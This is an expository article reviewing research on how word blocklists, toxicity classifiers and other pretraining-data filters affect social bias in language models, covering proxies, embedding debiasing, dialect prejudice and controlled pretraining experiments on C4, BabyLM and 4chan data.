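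The numbers also don't quite fit the description of the set. If each sentence had set off at least one of the four filters, the filters' rates for any group would add up to at least 100%. For cisgender mentions they add up to 77%, so the set must include sentences that none of the four flagged at the thresholds used for the table.

A few repetitive websites could have produced the striking Central American rates, since the audit gives no count for each region beyond a minimum of 50 sentences. The gap for transgender people is more credible because it is based on more sentences and appears with Shutterstock's list and all three guardrails. It could mean that the word "transgender" itself makes these systems more likely to flag a sentence, or that more of the flagged sentences came from pornography. Distinguishing between these explanations would require human judgements for each group.

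For the audit, two linguistics students read 500 sentences and decided whether they would remove each one, considering both the harm of keeping it and the harm of losing it. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that a filter had flagged and 91.3% of those that a guardrail had flagged.

One flagged sentence described a "baby dyke" and a drag queen as a story's most compelling characters. The Dolma classifier flagged another sentence that explained how doctors scrape skin from a wart to examine it. One student wanted to keep the wart sentence because people with warts might need the information.

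The 88.5% can't be used to estimate how much harmless text these filters delete from a corpus, because the researchers deliberately chose more sentences on which the systems disagreed, and those are likely to be borderline. Text that every system rejects, such as outright pornography, is probably easier to judge and was less likely to be in the sample. The two students, who had similar backgrounds, agreed on 85% of decisions. Their kappa was a moderate 0.46, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

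### What gets past the filters

Mendu and colleagues found that at least 2.1% of C4 was still toxic by their definition after blocklist filtering, which amounts to more than seven million pages if the rate holds for the whole corpus. Their categories include fraud guides and health disinformation, which a list of swear words is unlikely to catch. GPT-4o's labels were also imperfect. On a hand-labelled test set, 87% of the pages it labelled toxic were toxic, and it found 79% of the toxic ones. Still, *What's in the Box?* (2021), an earlier study of Common Crawl, also found hate speech and sexually explicit text after filtering.

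The simplest way to get a word past a blocklist is to change its spelling. Deas and colleagues found texts in the filtered C4 with "fuk" and with swear words partly replaced by asterisks. Adding each variant to the list helps only until someone thinks of another. It also doesn't help with new slurs. ISD, a research group that studies extremism, found that these appeared faster than blocklists could catch them.

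Other text gets through because it contains no blocked words. In the 2026 audit, all four filters passed a sentence from an advertisement in which a young woman offered "a very exclusive service" to a courteous man. All three guardrails flagged it. The ADL, an American organisation that monitors antisemitism and extremism, found that white supremacists swore less than is common on social media, which helped them avoid simple detection.

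The 2026 audit ran the guardrails on 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged, to measure what the filters had missed. MD-Judge put 2,948 of them, or 1.1%, in its category for toxic text and harmful portrayals of groups. This count probably overstates what the filters missed, since the two students would have kept most of what the guardrails flagged. It may also leave out biased sentences that MD-Judge failed to recognise.

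*Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) points out that lists of banned web addresses, such as those used for FineWeb and Llama 3, may work well against pornography but don't directly address offensive text elsewhere on the web.

A filter can also protect some groups better than others. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) tested AutoMod, the streaming site Twitch's moderation tool, with hateful messages about different groups. AutoMod blocked hate against Black people, men and people with mental disabilities more reliably than hate against other groups, and its blocklist stage was also uneven. AutoMod moderates live chat rather than training data, but a training blocklist could fail in the same way if the people who write it know more slurs for some groups than for others.

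The best evidence that a blocklist can reduce stereotyping in a corpus comes from *Data Caricatures*. Three readers judged texts that the C4 filter had deleted and texts it had kept. They looked only at texts that seemed to be written by people and had features of African American Language, which make up a small part of the corpus. They found stereotyping more often in the deleted texts than in the kept ones, and more often judged the deleted texts unsuitable for a language model to produce.

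Of the texts that the filter let through, the readers judged 24.5% to be stereotyping and 28.9% to be unsuitable. Many of these contained respelled or censored versions of words on the filter's list. Some came from companies imitating the dialect in their marketing. Of the texts in filtered C4 with features of the dialect, the readers thought 51% were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker.

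The 24.5% figure depends heavily on who read the texts. The three readers' agreement on stereotyping was no better than chance (kappa = −0.021), though each pair of readers shared only about 14 texts. Deas and colleagues did not give a detailed definition because they wanted each reader's own view. The readers agreed much better on whether a text contained the dialect (0.747).

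## Why can bias remain when the biased words are gone?

Even if a filter caught every slur, respelling and stereotyped remark, a model could still learn bias from the remaining text. A text about a woman usually contains signs of her gender besides "she", and these remain after the filter removes the pronoun. Researchers call such a sign a proxy, meaning a word, topic or style that predicts a group without naming it. "Husband" is a proxy for being a woman, volunteering at a mosque is a proxy for being Muslim, and a dialect can be a proxy for race.

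### A biography without its pronouns

Here is an invented biography of a doctor: "She trained in Leeds and runs a clinic for women with heart disease. Anna lives there with her husband and two sons."

A biography can still reveal its subject's gender after "she", "her" and "Anna" are deleted. Suppose half the biographies in a dataset are about women, "husband" appears in 6% of the women's and 0.5% of the men's, and "women" appears in 9% and 3%. A biography containing "husband" is 12 times as likely to be about a woman as a man, and "women" multiplies those odds by 3. If the two words occur independently within each group, a biography containing both is about a woman with odds of 36 to 1, or a probability of 97%.

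Weaker proxies, which few people would think to put on a blocklist, also add up. If a biography contains ten words that are each 1.1 times as common in women's biographies as in men's, the odds that it describes a woman are 1.1^10, or 2.6 to 1, which is a probability of 72%.

Proxies cause bias when they help with a model's task. If most nurses in the training data are women, a classifier that guesses people's jobs will make fewer errors by treating "husband" as evidence for "nurse" and against "surgeon". It will then miss some female surgeons.

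De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, tested whether bias remains after gendered words are removed, using 397,340 English biographies from Common Crawl that covered 28 occupations. They trained three kinds of classifier to predict each person's occupation, once on the full text and once on text scrubbed of first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs".

On the full text, the simplest classifier recognised 71% of the male surgeons but only 54.5% of the female ones. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons and 11.6% of those it recognised, so a recruiter who relied on it would see a smaller share of women than there is in the profession.

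Scrubbing shrank the gaps between men and women, and the classifiers stayed about as accurate as before. But some gaps were still large, and they still tended to favour the gender that was already more common in the occupation. The table shows the correlation between the share of women in an occupation and the classifier's advantage in recognising women over men. A value of 0 would mean no link.

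| Classifier | Full text | Scrubbed text |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Averaged word embeddings | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Neural network | 0.82 | 0.74 |

De-Arteaga and colleagues tested how much gender information was left by training other classifiers to predict gender from the scrubbed text. They used equal numbers of men and women from each occupation, so random guessing would be right half the time. The word-count classifier was right 65.5% of the time and the neural network 68.2%. This neural gender classifier relied most on "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". The network that predicted occupations also gave "women" more weight after scrubbing than before, which suggests that it was using the word in place of the missing pronouns.

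### Deleting the proxies as well

Deleting the proxies as well can reduce bias. In *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024) tested this on BERT, a small Google model with 110 million parameters, using the same biographies with the pronouns already removed. Giving each occupation equal numbers of men and women did not change the bias. They then picked the 75 words whose embeddings were closest to words such as "he" and "she", checked them by hand and deleted them all. Downstream bias fell for every occupation.

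Their other experiment seems to contradict this. They fine-tuned BERT to recognise toxic comments, using nearly 130,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. Such a classifier tends to flag harmless comments that mention terms like "gay" or "queer". Baksi and colleagues deleted training comments containing any of 25 identity terms, as a word filter would. This reduced the bias only in a version of BERT that had not been pretrained, and only when every mention was removed.

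The two results are compatible because the deleted words appeared in one test and probably not in the other. Measuring bias against comments that mention "gay" requires testing the model on such comments. Pretrained BERT already had associations with the word, and the fine-tuned classifier labeled "gay" as toxic even when it was the whole comment. A model without pretraining has no such associations, so if the word is also missing from its fine-tuning data, it has no information about the word.

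In the biography experiment, the researchers appear to have deleted the 75 words from the test biographies too, so the model had fewer gender cues to use, whatever it had learned in pretraining. De-Arteaga and colleagues found a related effect in 2019. When they restored "she" to the biographies, a network trained on scrubbed biographies paid more attention to the word than a network trained on the full text did. They attributed this to the network's word embeddings, which had been learned from other text.

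This explanation fits both results, but the two tasks differ in other ways, and nobody has tested it by changing one thing at a time. If it is right, a developer who wants the benefit of scrubbing must also scrub whatever users give the model. That would remove some useful information, since "women" and "mother" help describe the work of a gynaecologist or a midwife.

### What newer models infer from a résumé

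Larger models are much better at spotting proxies. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 résumés without names for jobs in Singapore, then made 40 versions of each by adding languages, hobbies, activities and volunteering typical of different groups. They tested 18 models on these résumés, including some from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the models scored at least 0.925 at identifying ethnicity and 0.911 at identifying gender. They inferred ethnicity from languages, and gender from hobbies and activities. The models also tended to favour résumés with details typical of Chinese or white men, although the qualifications were the same.

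These signs were deliberately stereotyped, such as baking for women and building computers for men, so gender is probably harder to infer from real résumés. But a single line can be enough to produce bias. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymised résumés. The college was either historically Black, such as Howard, or mostly white, such as Georgetown, and the models showed bias between the two groups. A college also signals prestige and region, but race probably contributed, because the bias shrank when the researchers removed directions linked to race from the models' internal representations.

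A model that can infer someone's group doesn't necessarily treat them differently. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) gave nine open models 620 résumés that all listed English as the only language. The models still identified the intended background 75.7% of the time. They were always right when the clues were obvious, and right 8.6% to 69% of the time when the clues were faint. Yet any common effect of background on the scores they gave applicants was smaller than 0.13 points out of 100.

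Chen and Xiao also found that a badly designed test can make models look biased. When they forced the models to choose between an Anglo résumé and a non-Anglo one, the ratio of selection rates was 0.39, which would normally suggest severe discrimination. The difference disappeared once the models could declare a tie. Forced choice doesn't explain the Singapore results, because Tan and colleagues also allowed ties, but the two studies used different models and clues.

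Synthetic data can contain proxies even if nobody put them there. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) had ChatGPT, Gemini and Qwen models write German résumés for people with different names but identical qualifications. Gender was still recoverable after the researchers anonymised the text and neutralised its gendered wording. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a 2025 discovery by Cloud and colleagues that traits can even pass between related models through text with no visible reference to those traits.

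### Word embeddings that still cluster by gender

Researchers met the same problem when they tried to remove gender from word embeddings. In 2016 Bolukbasi and colleagues measured a word's gender bias by how far its embedding pointed along the line from "she" to "he":

bias(w) = w · (he − she)

They then set this value to zero for words that should be neutral, such as "nurse". A toy example with three numbers per word, the first of which stands for gender, shows what this leaves behind:

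| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (−0.6, 0.7, 0.1) | (0, 0.7, 0.1) |
| receptionist | (−0.5, 0.7, 0.2) | (0, 0.7, 0.2) |
| captain | (0.5, 0.1, 0.8) | (0, 0.1, 0.8) |

The measured bias is now zero for all three words. But "nurse" still has a cosine similarity of 0.99 to "receptionist" and only 0.26 to "captain", so the stereotypically female jobs are still grouped together.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that bias can remain in real embeddings after debiasing. They tested the 2016 method and one from 2018 that gathers gender information during training into a single number that users can drop. They took the 500 most male-associated and 500 most female-associated words, excluding words such as "mother" that are gendered by definition, and had a program sort them into two clusters without gender labels. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 words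 to predict the original gender association of 4,000 others.

| Test | 2016 method, before | 2016 method, after | 2018 method, before | 2018 method, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier predicts gender | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

These were the most strongly gendered words in the vocabulary, so the figures would probably be lower for ordinary words. The experiment also changed embeddings rather than training text. But a word filter that deletes sentences pairing "she" with "nurse" could easily have a similar result, because "nurse" would still appear in the same kinds of sentence as "receptionist" and "caregiver".

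Newer methods remove much more. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) looked for dimensions to drop that would leave male and female words spread out in the same way. In one set of word embeddings, this cut a classifier's accuracy at predicting gender from 100% to 51.8%, where chance is 50%. So it is possible to remove the clusters that Gonen and Goldberg found.

Removing gender from whole biographies loses more information about occupation, because gender and occupation overlap. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) reduced this loss by training a network to produce a version of each representation that is independent of gender but still contains enough information to rebuild the original once the gender is supplied. Both studies used BERT's representations of the biographies.

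| Representation | Gender predicted correctly | Occupation predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| Saillenfest and Lemberger, 150 dimensions kept | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Saillenfest and Lemberger, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Simai and colleagues | about 56% | about 74% |
| Guessing | 53.5% | 33.5% |

Even when gender can be predicted only at near-chance accuracy, a classifier may treat men and women unequally. With 50 dimensions kept, the typical gap between how often a classifier recognised men's and women's occupations fell from 15.6 percentage points to 8.2. Simai and colleagues warn that erasure doesn't guarantee fairness. They assume in their proof that gender is independent of everything else in the text, which is untrue of biographies.

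### Prejudice against a dialect

A dialect is harder to filter out than a proxy word such as "husband", because it affects the grammar of a whole text. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on tweets in African American English and in standard American English. Some tweets came in pairs with the same meaning, such as "they be feelin too real" and "they feel too real". The prompts never mentioned race. The researchers measured how likely each model was to describe the writer as, for example, "lazy" or "intelligent".

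Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. In the older models, the five adjectives most strongly linked to African American English included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". These three were also among the five adjectives that Americans most often chose for African Americans in a 1933 study. When asked about African Americans directly, the models gave much more positive answers. The researchers use the term "covert" for prejudice that appears only through dialect.

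The bias also affected the models' decisions. They matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, they convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of standard English. In murder cases, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of speakers of African American English and 22.8% of speakers of standard English.

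Training with human feedback, in which people's ratings steer a model's answers, reduced only the open bias in the models' answers. The researchers compared GPT-3, which had no such training, with GPT-3.5, which did. On a scale from −2 (least favorable) to 2 (most favorable), the adjectives the models linked to African Americans when the group was named improved from 0.22 to 1.05. The adjectives linked to African American English stayed at about −1.

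Hofmann and colleagues suggest that data filtering likewise removes open racism but leaves covert prejudice. They found this prejudice in models including T5, which was trained on C4, so C4's blocklist didn't prevent it. But without a T5 trained on unfiltered text for comparison, we can't tell whether the blocklist made the prejudice weaker or stronger.

Later work found covert prejudice in newer models. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model rate 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits. When the models rated each tweet separately, they generally favoured standard English, mostly by small to moderate amounts. When they saw both tweets together, the differences grew, by an average of 52% for DeepSeek-V3. This matters for hiring, where a model may have to compare candidates.

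Naming the dialect often made the bias in side-by-side comparisons worse, which Kondapally and colleagues present as contradicting the 2024 study by Hofmann's team. Both findings may be right, because Hofmann's team named a group of people, while Kondapally's named a way of writing. Some of the largest differences were in how "articulate" or "incoherent" the tweets seemed, so the models may partly have been reacting to informal spelling. However, the 2024 study had also tested misspelled text and other dialects, which did not fully explain the prejudice.

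Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, compared Llama 3 70B before and after alignment, the later training meant to make a model helpful and harmless. When they asked directly whether "black" goes with words such as "revolver", biased answers fell from 49.6% to 8.1% after alignment. When they instead asked the model to match "black" and "white" with such words, biased answers rose from 64.1% to 91.4%. An unbiased model would score 50% on this second test.

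That increase may come mainly from the ambiguity of "black" and "white". When Sun and colleagues replaced the words with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the aligned model gave biased answers only 38.5% of the time. They think the model had represented the words as colours and so didn't apply what it had learned about racism. When they made a smaller version of the model represent the words as races, biased answers dropped from 97.3% to 71.2%. If a model has to recognise race to avoid racial bias, deleting most mentions of race from its training data could make it more biased.

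### Could a few explicit statements do most of the harm?

Explicit bias may still be harmful. A defender of word filters can argue that blunt statements have a disproportionate effect on the stereotypes a model learns. "Women are bad at maths" directly states a generalisation that a model would otherwise have to infer from thousands of texts. Training also tends to change a model more after a badly predicted word than after a well predicted one, so an unusual claim may have more effect than a routine sentence. Deleting a small number of texts might then remove much of the stereotype, even if every proxy remained.

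When Baksi and colleagues left a small number of comments mentioning a term such as "gay" in the fine-tuning data, BERT without pretraining became as biased as the pretrained version. This suggests that a model can learn much of its bias from a few texts, although the comments were labelled toxic or harmless and did not necessarily state a stereotype. The few texts that a word filter misses could therefore undo most of the filter's effect.

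Explicit words carry some of the bias in biographies. When De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted first names and swapped "he" with "she", their classifiers changed between 4.6% and 12.2% of their predictions. But pronouns only identify a person's gender, so this result is little evidence of how much a model learns from stereotyped claims about gender.

Even covert prejudice may come partly from explicit text. Hofmann and colleagues point to "mock ebonics", in which people parody African American English online. Deleting these parodies might weaken the prejudice, but many contain no word that a blocklist would include.

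Training with human feedback suppressed open racism but left the covert kind unchanged. This does not rule out the argument, because human feedback comes after the model has been pretrained on the explicit statements. Only pretraining a model without those statements and comparing it with a size-matched control would show how much of the covert prejudice came from them.

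## Does pretraining on filtered text produce a less biased model?

Pretraining on filtered text produced a less biased model in the cleanest test so far. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) pretrained a small model on a corpus with and without its toxic sentences and, as a control, without the same number of harmless sentences. Removing the toxic sentences clearly lowered the model's bias scores, and removing harmless ones did not lower them as much. However, they picked the toxic sentences with classifiers rather than a word list, and their bias tests measured only the model's word probabilities, not its behavior on tasks.

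### Deleting the toxic sentences from a small corpus

Few researchers have pretrained the same model on filtered and unfiltered text and compared the results, partly because pretraining even a simple model like BERT takes more than 500 GPU hours. Trhlik and colleagues cut this to about 30 hours by using a BERT-like model from the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to build good models from about as many words as a 13-year-old has heard. The challenge's corpus has 100 million words, including speech to children, children's books, subtitles and Wikipedia.

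The corpus is less innocent than it sounds. Two classifiers, one for toxicity and one for hate speech, flagged about 3.4% of its sentences. The researchers read 200 of these and agreed that the vast majority were toxic. They then changed the corpus in three ways and trained a new model on each version:

- They deleted every flagged sentence. Bias fell clearly, and the model became slightly worse at language.
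- They had a large model, Llama 3.3 70B, rewrite the flagged sentences politely. Bias barely fell, and the model became slightly better at language.
- They kept the flagged sentences and deleted an equal number of harmless ones. The model lost as much language ability as with the first method, but bias did not fall as far.

The bias score was the average of the StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs scores, and the language score was the average of three tests of grammar and basic world knowledge. Every model trained for about 140,000 steps regardless of corpus size, so sentences in the smaller corpora were repeated slightly more often.

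The control is essential because models that are worse at language tend to look less biased. The correlation between language and bias scores was 0.83 across nine BabyLM models and 0.75 across 16 standard models. As an invented example, suppose the original model scores 56 for bias, the control 55 and the model trained without toxic sentences 53. One point of the three-point drop then comes from losing text of any kind, and the other two come from losing toxic text.

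The control deleted the same number of sentences but did not match their subjects. Toxic sentences probably mention women, Black people and other groups more often than random sentences do, so deleting them may also have reduced what the model learned about these groups. A model that has learned little about a group tends to score near 50, the unbiased score. Ruling out this explanation would require a control that deletes harmless sentences about the same groups. Trhlik and colleagues report repeat runs with different random seeds only for another experiment, in which they swapped gendered words.

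They suggest that rewriting achieved so little because it brought Llama's own style and biases into the corpus. A simpler possible reason is that their prompt told Llama not to change the meaning, so a sneer about women drivers can become "Women are often less confident drivers", which is polite but still a stereotype. If so, the claims in the toxic sentences did more harm than the rude words, which would be a problem for a filter that looks only for rude words. In this corpus, though, many of the flagged sentences contained slurs or obscenities, so a blocklist would probably have caught a good part of them.

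### Swapping the people in the text

Trhlik and colleagues also used the same model to test two methods that delete nothing. One was counterfactual augmentation, which adds copies of sentences with the group terms swapped. They did this for every sentence with a gendered term, which made the corpus 59% larger. The model learned some grammar more slowly at first but nearly caught up, and its bias stopped growing early in training. The curves were much the same across four random seeds.

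This experiment also had a control, which added copies of random sentences instead. The model's language score dropped by the same amount, but its bias fell only slightly. So most of the original reduction in bias came from balancing the genders.

The other method, perturbation augmentation, replaces text instead of adding to it. A model trained for this goes through the corpus in short chunks, picks a word that refers to a person's gender or race, and rewrites the chunk with a different gender or race chosen at random. In one chunk, a girl called Catherine became a boy called Cameron. The rewriting changed gender in 79% of the chunks and race in 5.9%.

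Perturbation reduced bias more than swapping did, and slightly improved the model's language. The researchers think the rewriting model may have fixed some badly formed sentences. They had no control that fixed sentences without changing the people mentioned, so these fixes could also have caused some of the reduction in bias. Still, a 2022 study by Qian and colleagues found a similar pattern with RoBERTa, a larger relative of BERT, using about 800 times as much computing.

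### C4's blocklist put to the test

The best evidence on an actual word filter is older. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each on different versions of C4 and the Pile, a collection of 22 sources such as books, code and web pages. They applied Shutterstock's blocklist to a version of C4 that had not been filtered with it. They also tried deleting pages based on their scores from Perspective, a classifier trained on online comments to rate toxicity from 0 to 1.

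The table shows the results on C4. The identity score is the average rate of toxic replies to prompts about gender, race and religion. The next column shows how often a model wrote something toxic at least once in 25 attempts to continue a harmless prompt. For the last column, the researchers fine-tuned each model to recognise toxic text and compared it with the unfiltered model.

| Filter | Text kept | Identity score | Toxic after a harmless prompt | Recognising toxic text |
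|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 3.9 | 41.8% | – |
| Word list | 78.6% | 2.3 | 31.8% | −1.8% |
| Classifier, above 0.7 | 85.8% | 2.4 | 34.8% | −1.6% |
| Classifier, above 0.5 | 75.8% | 1.8 | 30.0% | −1.8% |
| Classifier, above 0.3 | 60.8% | 1.2 | 19.8% | −5.2% |

Filtering with the blocklist made the model write less toxic text about people. On the Pile, the identity score likewise fell from 4.6 to 2.5. On C4, the classifier got almost the same result as the blocklist while deleting 14% of the text instead of 21%. But this comparison favours the classifier, because Perspective was used both to filter its training text and to score the models' replies.

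Longpre and colleagues did not include a size-matched control, but their experiments with quality filtering partly substitute for one. They filtered C4 with a classifier that rates text more highly if it resembles Wikipedia and books. Deleting the lowest-rated 27% of the text raised the identity score from 3.4 to 4.3, and deleting the highest-rated 27% raised it to 4.1. So losing a quarter of the corpus doesn't by itself make a model less toxic. The score is noisy, though. Unfiltered C4 scored 3.9 in one set of results and 3.4 in the other.

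The identity score is also an average over groups, and a lower average doesn't mean fairer treatment. Suppose a model gives toxic replies to 6% of prompts about Muslims and 2% of prompts about Christians. If a filter lowers these rates to 4% and 1%, the average falls from 4% to 2.5%, but prompts about Muslims now get toxic replies four times as often as prompts about Christians, up from three times. A model can also get a better score just by swearing less. The researchers did not test their models for stereotypes or for prejudice against dialects, so their experiment doesn't show whether C4's blocklist reduced either.

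As the last column shows, filtering abuse out of the pretraining data makes a model worse at recognising it, even after fine-tuning on labelled examples. This matters for content moderation, where missed abuse leaves its targets unprotected. The model best at recognising toxic text was pretrained on C4 with the least toxic 8% removed. Longpre and colleagues therefore advise developers to keep toxic text in pretraining and curb toxic output later.

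### Worse at text by and about minorities

Two years earlier, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) found a different drawback in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*. They pretrained 1.4-billion-parameter models on C4 after removing pages whose Perspective scores exceeded one of three thresholds. The blocklist had already filtered their version of C4, so they were testing the effect of adding a classifier to a word filter.

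They measured how well each model predicted text by its loss per token, the average of −log(probability) for the tokens that actually come next. Lower is better. The table gives the loss separately for pages that Perspective rates as almost certainly harmless (below 0.1) and pages it rates as probably toxic (0.5 or more).

| Pages deleted | Pages kept | Toxic after a harmless prompt | Loss, harmless pages | Loss, toxic pages |
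|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 44% | 2.30 | 2.62 |
| Above 0.2 | 85% | 28% | 2.33 | 3.16 |
| Above 0.1 | 57% | 20% | 2.32 | 3.28 |
| Above 0.05 | 22% | 17% | 2.47 | 3.52 |

With the strictest filter, the model's loss rose by 0.17 on harmless pages and by 0.90 on toxic pages. On average, the model gave the right token about 16% less probability on harmless pages and about 59% less on toxic ones. Developers may welcome the rise on toxic pages, since a model that assigns abusive text a lower probability will write less of it.

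But filtering also raised the loss unevenly on text that was not chosen for being toxic. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about actresses and actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. The filtered model predicted the sentences about actresses less well than those about actors. Among ethnic groups, the unfiltered model had the lowest loss on sentences about Hispanic Americans, and filtering raised the loss most on those sentences. Filtering also raised the loss more on tweets in African American English than on tweets in white-aligned English, although the unfiltered model already predicted the former less well (5.53 against 4.77).

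Welbl and colleagues had no size-matched control, and their strictest filter deleted 78% of the pages. Some of these losses might therefore have come from training on less varied text. Random deletion could also hurt rare dialects more than common ones.

The loss can also hide a bias. The researchers prove this for a filter on a model's output. If such a filter lets every text through with a probability of at least ε, then the filtered model gives each text at least ε times its old probability. For a text of n tokens, the loss per token can rise by at most:

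−(log ε) / n

A filter that blocked 99% of texts about women and none about men would raise the loss on a 100-token text by at most log(100)/100, or 0.046. That increase looks negligible even though almost every text about women is gone. The researchers warn that the same problem may affect filters on training data, so a small gap in loss is poor evidence that a filter treats groups equally.

When the prompt was a tweet in African American English, human raters judged 11% of the unfiltered model's continuations toxic, but only 2% of those from the most strictly filtered model. For white-aligned English, the figures were 10% and 4%. With 100 samples for each, the difference between dialects could easily be chance. Filtering made the model worse at predicting African American English, but it did not make the model's continuations of that dialect more toxic.

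Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found a similar pattern without filtering any pretraining data. They made a pretrained GPT-2 less toxic by fine-tuning it on harmless comments or by steering its output. All their methods relied on comments that people had labelled as toxic or harmless. One steering method multiplied the model's perplexity (the exponential of its loss) by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities.

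Xu and colleagues attribute the problem to the labels. Raters unfamiliar with African American English often mistake it for abuse, and a lot of real abuse mentions minorities, so both the dialect and mentions of minorities become signs of toxicity. A classifier trained on such labels will delete too much harmless text containing either. A blocklist has the same problem, but its mistakes are easier to find because anyone can read the list.

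### Choosing pages by likelihood

A third way to choose pages uses a language model instead of a word list or toxicity labels. In *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021) wrote short sentences typical of racist, jingoistic or hateful writing. They appended each sentence to the opening of a web page and used a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to calculate how likely it was to come next. They then deleted the pages that made these sentences most likely, since a white supremacist slogan is a more natural continuation of a white supremacist's blog than of a recipe.

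A second filter, applied after a blocklist, removed another 3.7% of the corpus. Models with 355 million parameters trained on the remaining data wrote less toxic text than models trained on unfiltered data or on data filtered only with the blocklist. They also did better than the blocklist-only models on two tests of language modelling, although the models trained on unfiltered data did best. In a separate comparison of two smaller models, filtering with the blocklist lowered accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage from 49.0% to 46.2%.

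The method still made many mistakes. People who read a sample of the pages marked for deletion found that 9.4% were harmful, 5.9% discussed or opposed harmful views, and 83% were harmless. Only 0.7% of the pages marked to be kept were harmful, so the method did target the right part of the corpus, but imprecisely. Sentences about politics worked better than ones about sexism or homophobia, which makes the method less promising for gender bias. Ngo and colleagues measured only toxicity and did not compare how their models treated different groups.

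### Adding toxic text on purpose

All these experiments except the one on GPT-2 tested models straight after pretraining, but the public mostly uses models that have had further training. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that this further training can reverse the result. They kept the amount of C4 text constant and added different amounts of text from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse, so that it made up between 0% and 25% of the data. They chose the toxic text by its source, not by words or scores. They then pretrained two billion-parameter models on each mixture, using different random seeds.

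Training on more 4chan data made the models more toxic, but it also made the toxicity easier to remove. To steer the models away from toxicity, the researchers found a direction in their internal activations that corresponds to it and pushed the activations the opposite way as the models wrote. After steering, the models trained on about 10% 4chan data were the least toxic. Models trained on more 4chan data than that were more toxic, but still less toxic than the steered models trained only on C4.

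Stronger steering also makes a model's language worse, so models should have about the same loss to be compared fairly. The table shows average toxicity (from 0 to 100) for prompts from ToxiGen, whose toxic prompts target 13 demographic groups, and RealToxicityPrompts, which covers toxic text more generally.

| Training data | Steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
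| C4 only | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| C4 only | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |

At nearly the same loss, the 4chan model was less than half as toxic on ToxiGen but no better on RealToxicityPrompts. The advantage also appeared with more common methods. After training on pairs of better and worse answers, the model with 10% 4chan scored 27.5 on ToxiGen, compared with 38.9 for the C4 model, but the gap was small after ordinary fine-tuning on example conversations (37.6 against 39.3).

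Li and colleagues explain this through what they call entanglement. A model has to represent far more features of text than it has dimensions, so the directions for different features overlap. They define the entanglement of a feature i, with direction vᵢ of length 1, as its largest overlap with any other feature:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j other than i

If there are N features in M dimensions, their average entanglement can't fall below √((N − M) / ((N − 1)M)). The researchers trained a toy model with 12 features in 4 dimensions, for which the minimum is 0.43, but most features had an entanglement of about 0.8. A feature that was rare in the training data started out more entangled than the others and became less so as the researchers added examples of it.

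A large overlap makes steering less precise. If the direction for toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with the direction for mentions of gay people, pushing the model one unit away from toxicity also pushes it 0.8 units away from mentioning gay people. This would be much like the harm Xu and colleagues found. If a model was trained on enough abusive text to distinguish abuse from mentions of the people it targets, a developer can suppress the abuse with less damage.

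This is a plausible mechanism, but the main experiment doesn't isolate it. 4chan posts are informal and argumentative as well as abusive, and C4 has little text of this kind. A control with the same amount of harmless forum chat would show how much of the benefit came from the abuse. The researchers also measured toxicity, not stereotypes, so a model that favored male surgeons in polite language would have passed.

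### Why the results differ

The studies chose text in different ways and measured different things, which accounts for much of their apparent disagreement.

| Study | What chose the text | Model | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trhlik and colleagues | Classifiers, sentence by sentence | Small, BERT-like | Preference for stereotyped wording | Lower after deletion |
| Longpre and colleagues | Word list or classifier scores, by page | 1.5 billion parameters | Toxic replies | Fewer after either filter |
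| Welbl and colleagues | Classifier scores, after a word list | 1.4 billion | Loss on text by or about groups | Rose most for minorities |
| Ngo and colleagues | Likelihoods, after a word list | 355 million | Toxic replies | Fewer |
| Li and colleagues | Source (4chan added) | 1 billion | Toxic replies after steering | Fewest with some 4chan |

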